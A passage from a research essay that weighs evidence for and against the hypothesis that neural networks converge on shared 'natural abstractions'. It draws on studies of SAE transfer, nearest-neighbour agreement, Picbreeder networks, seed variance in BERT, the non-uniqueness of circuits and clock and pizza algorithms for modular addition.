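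When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the score stayed about the same. Agreement remained much higher between networks that had learned from the same kind of data. With k fixed, two language models of different sizes, or two image networks with different training, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

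Shi and colleagues measured how fast the score falls as the number of pictures grows from 256 to 16,384, with k = 10. Chance agreement would halve with each doubling. The typical score fell by about a third per doubling for an image network and a language model, by about 14% for two image networks, and by less than 1% for two Pythia models that differed only in their training seed.

Agreement between two Pythia models doesn't fall as the comparison becomes finer, though it should if networks picked up arbitrary concepts depending on their random start. Yet two SAEs trained on a single Pythia model often share fewer than half of their features. The Pythia models in the two experiments differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that most of the disagreement between SAE dictionaries comes from how SAEs divide the activity rather than from what the networks have learned.

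Image networks and language models still differ when the text is very detailed. Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large set of categorized images. Longer descriptions raised the agreement with image networks, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. By CKA, an image network and a language model then agreed 83 to 92% as well as two image networks did. The figure was only 51 to 58% when measured by how similarly they ranked all pairs of pictures. This gap is what you would expect if the networks share the few broadest distinctions, which dominate CKA, but arrange the details differently.

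Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks have different "Umwelten", the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the separate perceptual worlds of different animals. But a low neighbour score doesn't imply different concepts. In the example with eight animals, both networks store species, colour and pose perfectly, with the same boundaries, yet they share no nearest neighbours. The only difference is how much weight they give each property. If image networks give more weight to the angle of a car and language models to its make, both may have both concepts. Koepke and colleagues' result counts against a single shared measure of similarity, which Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies and natural abstractions don't require.

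### Translating between networks

Another approach is to look for individual parts that correspond, or for a map that turns one network's activity into another's. According to Koepke and colleagues, Dravid and colleagues found in 2023 that image networks with different architectures, tasks and training data have units for similar visual concepts, which they called Rosetta neurons. Bricken and colleagues showed with two small language models that SAE features can also be paired by when they are active.

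Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activity. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, with a small trained layer in between, and see whether the combination works. According to Koepke and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues showed that a learned linear map could connect an image network to a language model without changing either network.

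SAEs can also transfer between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues, who used linear maps with a constant shift to transfer SAEs between language models of different sizes. Starting a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's SAE saved a good deal of computation. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs usually transfer from a language model to the chat assistant built from it. This is weaker evidence of convergence, because the assistant starts with the original model's weights.

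With all these methods, the map itself can create some of the agreement. A linear map fitted from 768 neurons to pure noise, using 1,024 inputs, will on average account for about 75% of the noise's variance (768/1,023). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that convergence on a finite sample is nearly trivial if the permitted maps are flexible enough.

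Testing the map on new inputs exposes this kind of overfitting, since a map fitted to noise will fail on them. But it doesn't rule out amplification. A linear map can take a direction that accounts for a thousandth of one network's activity and enlarge it until it resembles a major part of the other's. The first network does contain the information, which may be enough for someone who wants to transfer a probe between the networks. However, a successful map doesn't show that the concept is equally important in both networks, or that the first network uses it at all.

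Some researchers have found translations between networks without telling the method which inputs correspond. This would be much stronger evidence of similarity, because the map can't memorise the pairs. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings, such as pictures from only 100 categories, and don't extend to realistic data.

### A rotation that restores SAE transfer

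Matching two networks with a rotation is a stricter test than matching them with a general linear map, because a rotation can't amplify anything. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann tested whether a rotation is enough, using nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, trained from different seeds, and a tiny network that tracks nested brackets. In most layers of Pythia, an SAE trained on one model and applied to another did worse than always predicting the average activation vector. McCann then found the rotation that best lined up the two models' activation vectors on the same text. With this rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations were indistinguishable from random ones by several statistical tests.

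McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their directions without any rotation. On average, a feature's best match had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers. If random rotations separated the models, these cosines should be much lower. A random rotation in 512 dimensions sends a direction somewhere unrelated to where it started, and its best match among 4,096 unrelated features would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16.

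Something other than the models must therefore connect the SAEs, most likely a shared random start. Suppose both SAEs started with the same directions, and training moved each direction until its cosine with its starting point was 0.95. If the two SAEs' directions moved in unrelated ways, the cosine between matching directions would still be about 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. The Pythia SAEs may have moved this little, since McCann trained them on only 256 passages of 256 tokens each, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs can reconstruct activations well while hardly moving from their starting points. Paulo and Belrose suspected that a shared seed caused similar matches in Gemma Scope.

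McCann doesn't report the seeds of the SAEs, so this explanation is unconfirmed. McCann instead treats the high cosines as a real similarity that earlier studies, including Bricken and colleagues', had also found. But Bricken and colleagues paired features across networks by activity rather than direction, which avoids the problem. Until someone repeats the experiment with different SAE seeds, the 0.9 match shouldn't count as evidence that the models share features.

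The restored reconstruction is better evidence, but it is also weaker than it looks. On the bracket network, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same average and covariances as the real activity, and the SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance. A rotation may therefore succeed largely by lining up how the activity is spread out, even if the networks share no features.

Checking whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models is more informative. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.1 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation recovers some shared features, but most of a typical feature's activity still doesn't match across models. McCann also predicts that steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its output) will work in other models if they are rotated. The reported Pythia tests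 used only unrotated vectors, which failed to transfer.

### Shared data instead of a shared world

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but adds that there is no consensus on what networks converge to. They could be converging on the structure of the world or on the habits of the people who supplied the data.

Language models learn from overlapping parts of the internet. The image networks in these comparisons are also less independent of language than they seem. Of the five families of image networks Gröger and colleagues used, two were versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and a third learned from the human labels in ImageNet. The other two, DINOv2 and MAE, learned from pictures without labels or captions, but people still chose what to photograph.

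Architecture can produce agreement as well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because each untrained model gives similar vectors to similar passages, and shuffling removes the resulting agreement along with any that comes from training. For two language models, a better baseline is the score of untrained models on correctly paired text. The problem should be smaller when one network sees a picture and the other reads a caption, because pictures with similar pixels rarely have similarly worded captions unless they show similar things.

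*Convergence Without Understanding* concludes that learning makes models more different, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. The second conclusion may be too strong, because the scores show that architecture and data could account for the similarity but don't rule out a contribution from the world.

Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that the data have their structure because the world does. People mention cars and roads together because cars are usually on roads. This is a good reply for many concepts, but people also use human concepts to decide what is worth mentioning. A network could learn the concept of a weekend from text even if no mind without human institutions would form it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary human habits while keeping the world the same. For instance, they could train separate models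 on languages that divide up the colours differently and check whether the models still represent the same shades as similar.

### From shared neighbours to shared concepts

If every photograph of a cat has the same neighbours in two networks, both learn much the same thing from one photograph labelled "cat". The argument from children's word learning depends on this kind of agreement, so shared neighbours support the weaker version of 1b, in which the entries are whole spaces.

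They don't show that the list is discrete. Two networks could agree perfectly on which hues are similar without having any boundary between blue and green. They also don't show what makes the neighbours alike. If most cows in a collection are standing on grass, two networks could give the same neighbours for a picture of a cow even if one responds to the cow and the other to the grass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that without some criterion for what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared representation. It suggests looking at how networks use their representations in actual tasks. A picture of a cow on a beach would distinguish the two networks, but even a larger random collection might contain very few such pictures.

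The strength of the evidence from shared neighbours also depends on which networks are compared. Networks trained on the same kind of data make the same fine distinctions, so their concepts are unlikely to be accidents of the random seed. But these networks have too much in common to show what a very different mind would learn. Comparing image and language networks is a better test of that, but the evidence that they share neighbours is solid only for broad categories. This suggests that both could learn "cat" from a few examples, but not that both would put the boundary between cats and lynxes in the same place.

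## Networks that behave alike and represent differently

The critics' best evidence comes from networks that give the same outputs but represent their inputs differently. Researchers can see this difference without training a dictionary, so defenders of natural abstractions can't blame SAEs for it. Defenders usually reply that the networks' training was too narrow for natural abstractions to be of much use. This reply works for only some of the cases.

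### A change that no output reveals

Because a network's next layer can undo an invertible linear map, two networks can differ inside without differing in any output. In a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps, the hidden vector is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, gives the output

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output is the same as before, but the hidden vector is now Qh.

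For example, suppose W₁ and W₂ both leave their inputs unchanged. The inputs a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) then have hidden vectors at right angles, with a cosine of 0. With a semicolon between rows, let

Q = [1 1; 0 1] and Q⁻¹ = [1 −1; 0 1]

The hidden vector for a is still (1, 0), but the vector for b becomes (1, 1), so the cosine between them rises to 0.71. The second layer subtracts the second number from the first, which turns (1, 1) back into (0, 1). If the top-right entry of Q is 10 instead of 1, the cosine is 0.995, and the outputs still don't change.

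A linear probe still translates between these networks. But suppose each network learns a new label from a single example, a, and extends it to inputs with similar hidden vectors. The network with a cosine of 0.995 would apply the label to b, and the original wouldn't. So identical behaviour doesn't guarantee that two networks represent the same inputs as similar, which the argument from children's word learning depends on.

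More or richer data can't remove this difference, because data can determine only the product W₂W₁, and Q cancels out of it.

### Pressures that fix the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every choice of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. These solutions leave the hidden layer almost completely unconstrained. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a solution whose hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant.

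They then asked which extra demands would rule out such solutions. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights does. An error in the first layer's weights gets multiplied by W₂, and an error in the second layer's weights gets multiplied by the hidden activity, so large values in either place make the network fragile. Requiring it to do well on new examples or cope with noisy inputs doesn't rule them out, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

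In the two-by-two example, if all eight weights receive small random errors of equal size, the average damage depends on

(sum of squared hidden activities for a and b) + (sum of squared weights in the second layer)

The original network scores 2 + 2 = 4. The version with a cosine of 0.71 scores 3 + 3 = 6, and the version with a cosine of 0.995 scores 102 + 102 = 204. The lowest possible score is 4, which a network reaches only if Q is a rotation or reflection, and those leave every cosine unchanged. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that resisting noise in the weights determines how similar any two training inputs are in the hidden layer.

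Keeping the weights as small as possible also fixes the similarities, though not always to the same values. In the hierarchy task, the similarities followed the hierarchy in the network that best resisted weight noise, but they also reflected the raw inputs in the network with the smallest weights. Two networks under different pressures could therefore still have different similarities.

Networks with nonlinear steps can also change their representations without changing their behaviour. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants. It still gave every training image the same label as before. But they had to search for this solution deliberately. Ordinary training from small starting weights had produced hidden activity in which the similarities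 between images reflected the digits.

This supports a version of the hypothesis in which the learner's limits matter as much as the world does. Brains have noisy synapses, and gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, seems to produce small weights in many settings. If nearly all minds face such pressures, their representations could converge for that reason. But a defender who relies on this explanation has to give up the claim that the structure of the world alone is enough to make representations converge.

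### When nearly equal predictions aren't enough

The final layer of a language model has less freedom, because the model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens. It computes a vector f(x) for the text so far and has a vector g(y) for each token y. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models of the same width assign identical probabilities, these numbers must agree for every text and every pair of tokens. If the tokens are numerous and varied enough, the numbers determine f(x) through a set of linear equations, so the two models' final vectors must be related by an invertible linear map.

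In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly identical. They constructed pairs of models and made both models in each pair increasingly confident. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a similarity score that ignores linear maps stayed at about 0.001 out of 1. Very unlikely answers hardly affect the divergence, but they help determine where the vectors lie. Natural latents have a similar weakness, as the example with two million-bit strings showed.

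Nielsen and colleagues also found differences between networks trained in the ordinary way. These networks sorted photographs into ten categories and had to represent each photograph by two numbers before choosing a label. In one training run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another they lay between cars and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well (their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18), but they did not behave alike, since the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1.

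Trucks were next to cars both times, as a defender of natural abstractions would expect. Some of the disagreement may come from fitting ten categories into two dimensions, which leaves each category little room for neighbours. In a separate experiment on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks agreed more across random seeds, even though their final representations still had only two dimensions.

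### Two networks that draw the same skull

The most striking case comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site mutated the networks that drew those pictures to produce the next generation. Users didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and over many generations they found pictures of skulls, butterflies and apples.

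In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rewrote the network that draws the skull as a standard layered network without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical.

Each input is a position in the picture, so a neuron's responses to all inputs form a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output.

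Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder skull network opens and closes the mouth or makes one eye wink, and changing a single weight in the apple network swings the stem. In the trained skull network, changing a weight almost always breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it handles the skull's two sides separately, and "entangled" because things that should vary independently affect one another.

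"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" considers whether the trained network might have the same tidy parts as the Picbreeder network, but in rotated coordinates. Plotting the trained network's activity along its main directions of variation made it look only slightly more orderly. Varying the weights along random directions still distorted the trained network's skull, while the Picbreeder skull kept its symmetry. This makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a general linear map. Someone could test for one by fitting a linear map from the trained network's activity to the Picbreeder network's patterns on half the pixels, then checking it on the rest.

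Shared information means little here, because any layer that preserves a pixel's two coordinates contains all of that information. The result mainly challenges 1b, the claim that minds use roughly the same discrete abstractions.

The reply about narrow training works well for the skull's mouth. The network saw one skull with one fixed mouth, so nothing in its data showed that mouths open. The theory of natural latents also makes no prediction about this case, because it concerns what we can learn about one uncertain thing from another, and a single fixed picture contains no uncertainty.

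The reply is weaker for symmetry, which was present in the pixels. A network short of neurons would have benefited from storing one side and reusing it, but this network evidently had enough capacity to store both.

People also shaped the Picbreeder network. Symmetry appeared in its ancestry long before anything like a skull did, and users kept choosing descendants of the symmetric ancestor. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given the finished pictures as targets and no human guidance, produced more bloated networks. The network's recognisable parts therefore came partly from people's choices, so they are poor evidence that the world alone leads minds to such parts.

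In later work with these networks, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent, like evolution, can find well-organised solutions, but only for a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains both the evolved and the gradient-trained networks further on varied pictures, such as a skull whose mouth opens and closes, and measures how much the rest of the picture deteriorates. Most of the variations came from changing one weight in the Picbreeder network, which gives that network an advantage, but one control task uses a variation chosen to be incompatible with its structure.

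The evidence from large models is much thinner. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. They suggest that it had separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they point out that it might have learned one general procedure or just covered more cases with separate ones. A fractured network could therefore pass or fail such questions, and only looking inside it could show whether it is fractured.

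### What happens in a richer world

If narrow training explains the skull, then networks trained on data whose parts vary separately should represent those parts separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using small transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They ran five independent random processes at once and combined the five outputs at each step into one token. The network saw only these tokens, from a vocabulary of 433, and nothing indicated that each had five parts.

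Tracking each process takes two dimensions, so tracking all five separately takes 10. Tracking the combination as a single process would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the five-part description slightly wrong. The networks still learned that description first, and added dimensions to account for the noise only later in training. This suggests that transformers are biased towards separate parts, beyond what accurate prediction requires.

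The result fits the weaker version of 1b well, since each part is a two-dimensional space rather than a single direction. But Shai and colleagues built their world from independent parts, and the parts of the real world may be less independent.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, kept the world fixed as the positions of 5,075 real cities and varied the richness of the training. The transformers never saw the positions, only code names for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle formed by three.

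Networks trained on only one kind of question each arranged the cities in very different ways. Those trained on distances formed thread-like shapes, those trained on angles formed a surface, and even networks that differed only in their seed varied substantially. Networks trained on two or three kinds of question agreed much more, with a CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no kind of question in common. The single-task networks were also accurate on their own questions, so poor performance doesn't explain their disagreement. All the networks had the same architecture, so it can't explain why those trained on more kinds of question agreed more.

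This is the best evidence for the defenders' reply, because it shows the predicted change when training gets richer. But Park tested only small networks of one architecture, and every task was about the same map.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the new examples asked only about distances, the network could answer distance questions about the new cities but little else. When the examples combined distances with another task, a probe trained on the old cities located the new ones with nearly ten times the error it made when the examples left distances out. But a network that learned about the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others. So a network with a shared map won't necessarily add new things to it, which matters for 1c, the claim that minds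 can learn each other's abstractions.

### The same score from different rules

Networks with nearly equal test scores can also have learned different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on examples where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

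All 100 copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes one group of copies that used syntax and another that mostly checked whether the sentences shared words.

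The networks generalised differently from the same examples, which looks like the evidence that would count against 1b. But the two rules must have agreed on nearly all of the usual test, or the scores would have differed more. If they also agreed on nearly all of the training examples, the data did little to favour either rule. Both rules also use concepts that people have. A child who hears "apple" while looking at a red apple could think the word means the colour without lacking the concept of an apple. Similarly, all the copies may have represented who visited whom, with only some using it for this task. Running a probe for the subject of the sentence on all 100 copies could test this.

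Random seeds still affect newer language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning runs with identical data and settings varied by about twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. Large experiments like McCoy and colleagues' are rare because they are expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), for example, which studies how fine-tuning affects a model's cognitive biases, compares three seeds.

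Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions became more alike early in training and then moved sharply apart. Larger models later slowly came back together, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words and content words (such as nouns and verbs) than for common words and grammatical ones like "the".

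This is awkward for defenders, because content words name most of the things that natural abstractions are supposed to cover. Their best response is that small models lack the capacity to learn rare words well, and the better agreement among larger models supports it. But this response places the cause of the disagreement in the learner, while the reply about the skull placed it in the world. A defender who can choose between the two after seeing the results could explain away almost any disagreement.

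### How rich is rich enough

Defenders can make the reply about narrow training testable by tying it to particular concepts. Training data are rich enough for a concept if they contain many cases in which using it gives better predictions than the alternatives do. Researchers can check this before comparing any networks. The single skull fails this test for the concept of a mouth that opens, while Shai and colleagues' token streams pass it for the five processes. McCoy and colleagues' training data probably fail it for syntax, because they contain too few cases in which syntax predicts better than shared words. BERT's original training text should pass, since word order helps to predict what comes next.

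Researchers could then repeat McCoy and colleagues' experiment with a current model, adding training examples in which shared words give the wrong answer. They would test the copies on sentence types that are absent from the fine-tuning data but require the same grammatical knowledge. If the copies now agreed, narrow training would be a good explanation for the original spread. If they all did well on the added examples but still varied from 0% to 66% on the new sentence types, defenders of natural abstractions could no longer blame the data. They would also have little reason to blame the model's capacity if it had already handled such sentences.

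## Circuits that differ in their parts and agree in their algorithm

McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT had nearly the same score but followed different rules. Conversely, two circuits can share few parts and still carry out the same computation. Critics of natural abstractions can then cite the different parts, while defenders can cite the shared algorithm, so the dispute is about the level at which we should compare computations.

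Circuits bear on the hypothesis less directly than concepts do, but the intermediate steps of a circuit are often concepts too, like the windows and wheels in InceptionV1's car circuit. Researchers therefore need to know which steps a network goes through to tell which of those concepts it uses.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a circuit rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (whether its two inputs differ). The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

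They kept one combination of neurons and connections at a time, deleted the rest, and ran what was left as its own network. They counted it as a perfect circuit if it still computed XOR perfectly, and found 85 such circuits.

They then worked out which logic gates each neuron in a circuit could be. A neuron's activity can take many values but a gate outputs only 0 or 1, so they had to choose a cut-off. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.25 and an AND gate if it is 0.75. An interpretation counts if the gates chosen for the earlier neurons always give the right value for the later ones. The circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or about 45,500 in total.

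Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

To check whether certain neurons store "A AND B", you run the network on one input, copy those neurons' activity into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. For the input (1, 1), "A AND B" is 1 and the output is 0. If you replace that 1 with the value of "A AND B" for the input (1, 0), which is 0, the algorithm's output becomes 1, and the network's output should too. An alignment is perfect if the network passes this test for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

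They repeated the experiment with other seeds, logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks with none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

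These counts overstate the problem somewhat. If ten connections make no difference to the output, you can keep or drop each one, so one circuit counts as 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The competing formulas matter more, because AND and OR are different concepts. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong formula has few chances to fail.

Méloux and colleagues also trained networks to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then did not change significantly. The fall fits the defenders' reply that narrow training leaves a network's insides undetermined. The levelling off fits it less well, though all six gates took the same two inputs, so even these networks saw only four input combinations, apart from some added noise.

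### Different connections for the same job

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract several and check whether the differences between them matter. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the sixth word.

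They prepared five versions of the task. Four each used words from a different frequency range, and the fifth mixed the ranges. They extracted a circuit three times for each version in each model, which gave 75 circuits. Their extraction method, ACDC, tests each connection between a model's components and drops it if sending the wrong signal through it doesn't change the output much.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same range of word frequencies had on average only 39% of their combined connections in common, and two from different ranges had 37%. Nearly all the variation therefore came from the extraction, so the low overlap between ranges is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

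Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing connections were specialised. If they were, connections found only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. When they added the connections specific to one version to those common to all five, accuracy on the other versions rose by 81 to 97% of the gain on that version. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

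They also copied the model's internal state at the last word from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts used the same frequency range. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they report the result for the layer where copying worked best, usually at or near the end of the model. By then the state largely contains the answer, so copying it would carry the answer over however the model computed it.

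The circuits weren't fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits extracted with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

As a positive control, they trained small transformers on a task in which the first token selected one of two rules: copy the answer from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. They kept six models in which disabling the attention heads disrupted only the copying and disabling the other main components disrupted only the use of the table. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule. On average, the connections specific to one rule didn't help with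 the other at all.

The method can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate components. It could miss a difference in the signals those components send, because these circuits record only which components communicate. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which one attention head carried different signals for differently worded prompts. Comparing components alone doesn't establish whether two circuits perform the same computation.

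### Neurons that can replace each other

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked at individual neurons instead of connections. Naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower takes two steps, with France as the intermediate answer. For each question of this kind, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models from different families, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France") above the final one ("Paris"). Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

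Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, which is enough to explain this result without two rival circuits. Suppose "Paris" leads by 3.5 points and each neuron reduces the lead by one point. Any four neurons then change the answer, and 12 neurons can be split into three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7.5 points, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. As this would predict, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. However, Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

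In another experiment, a model relied on 12 neurons that passed the usual causal tests but did not appear to represent anything about the question. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from a question about a different capital, the preference hardly changed, because their activity was almost the same for every question.

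### Keeping only the stable parts

One response to unstable circuits is to discard the parts that come and go. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete a random selection of the example inputs, extract a circuit from the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the parts that appear in nearly every run. If p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs in which a part must appear, the kept parts provably stay the same after any r changes to the examples, with 99.9% confidence, where r is

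log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

In the main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. This gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single image. Other settings gave guarantees for up to 59 changes.

On one GPT-2 task, the certified circuit had 75% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was as accurate. In an image classifier's circuit for digital watches, the neurons that certification kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those it discarded responded to hands and wrists. So part of the instability comes from things that happen to appear in the examples.

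The certified image circuits were also more accurate on ordinary photographs, at 95% compared with 83%. I don't read much into this, because each circuit is scored only on images of its own class, so a circuit that assigned every image to that class would score 100%.

Stability also doesn't show that a circuit is unique. A method that always returned the same one of the 85 XOR circuits would be perfectly stable, even though the other 84 also work. The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the network's seed, so we can't use it to tell whether two networks would have matching circuits.

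### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have compared circuits across networks most closely for modular addition, in which sums wrap around at some number n. On a clock face, where n is 12, 10 + 4 = 2. Networks trained on this task typically place each number a on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

The whole number f is the frequency, the number of times you go around the circle as a increases from 0 to n. With f = 1, the numbers are in their usual order, as on a clock. A network normally uses several frequencies at once.

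*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) traces the first detailed explanation of how a neural network does modular addition to Nanda and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that the network adds angles. This is like adding 10 and 4 on a clock, where the hand turns to 10 and then four hours further, to 2. The explanation became known as the clock.

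Later that year, Zhong and colleagues described networks that seemed to take the midpoint of the two positions instead. For example, 3 + 5, 4 + 4 and 9 + 11 all equal 8 on the clock face, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 4 o'clock to 10 o'clock. Each sum has its own line through the centre, and these lines cut the face into slices, so the algorithm is called the pizza. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which lies on every line, so the network needs another frequency to work out that sum.

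The two kinds of network differed only in their attention mechanisms and training settings. Zhong and colleagues also reported finding both circuits in a single network. If that was right, networks could learn different algorithms from the same data, even for a task as simple as addition.

### One method with different frequencies

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, if n is a product of numbers with no common factors, you can identify any whole number below n from its remainders when divided by those factors. Take n = 91, which is 7 × 13. The numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

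A network narrows down the answer in a similar way, but with waves instead of exact remainders. In a simplified model, it gives each candidate answer k the score

score(k) = sum over its frequencies f of cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

Every wave is at its peak of 1 at the right answer, and some are lower at a wrong answer. With n = 59 and only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. Adding frequency 17 increases the lead over the closest competitor from 0.006 to 0.27. That competitor is now seven places away, where the frequency-17 wave is almost back at its peak because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than 2 × 59.

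McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads by a tenth of the maximum score when n = 59, and twelve are enough when n = 1,000,000. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks closely followed a logarithmic curve as n increased. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned input vectors are an exception and use roughly all n/2 frequencies.

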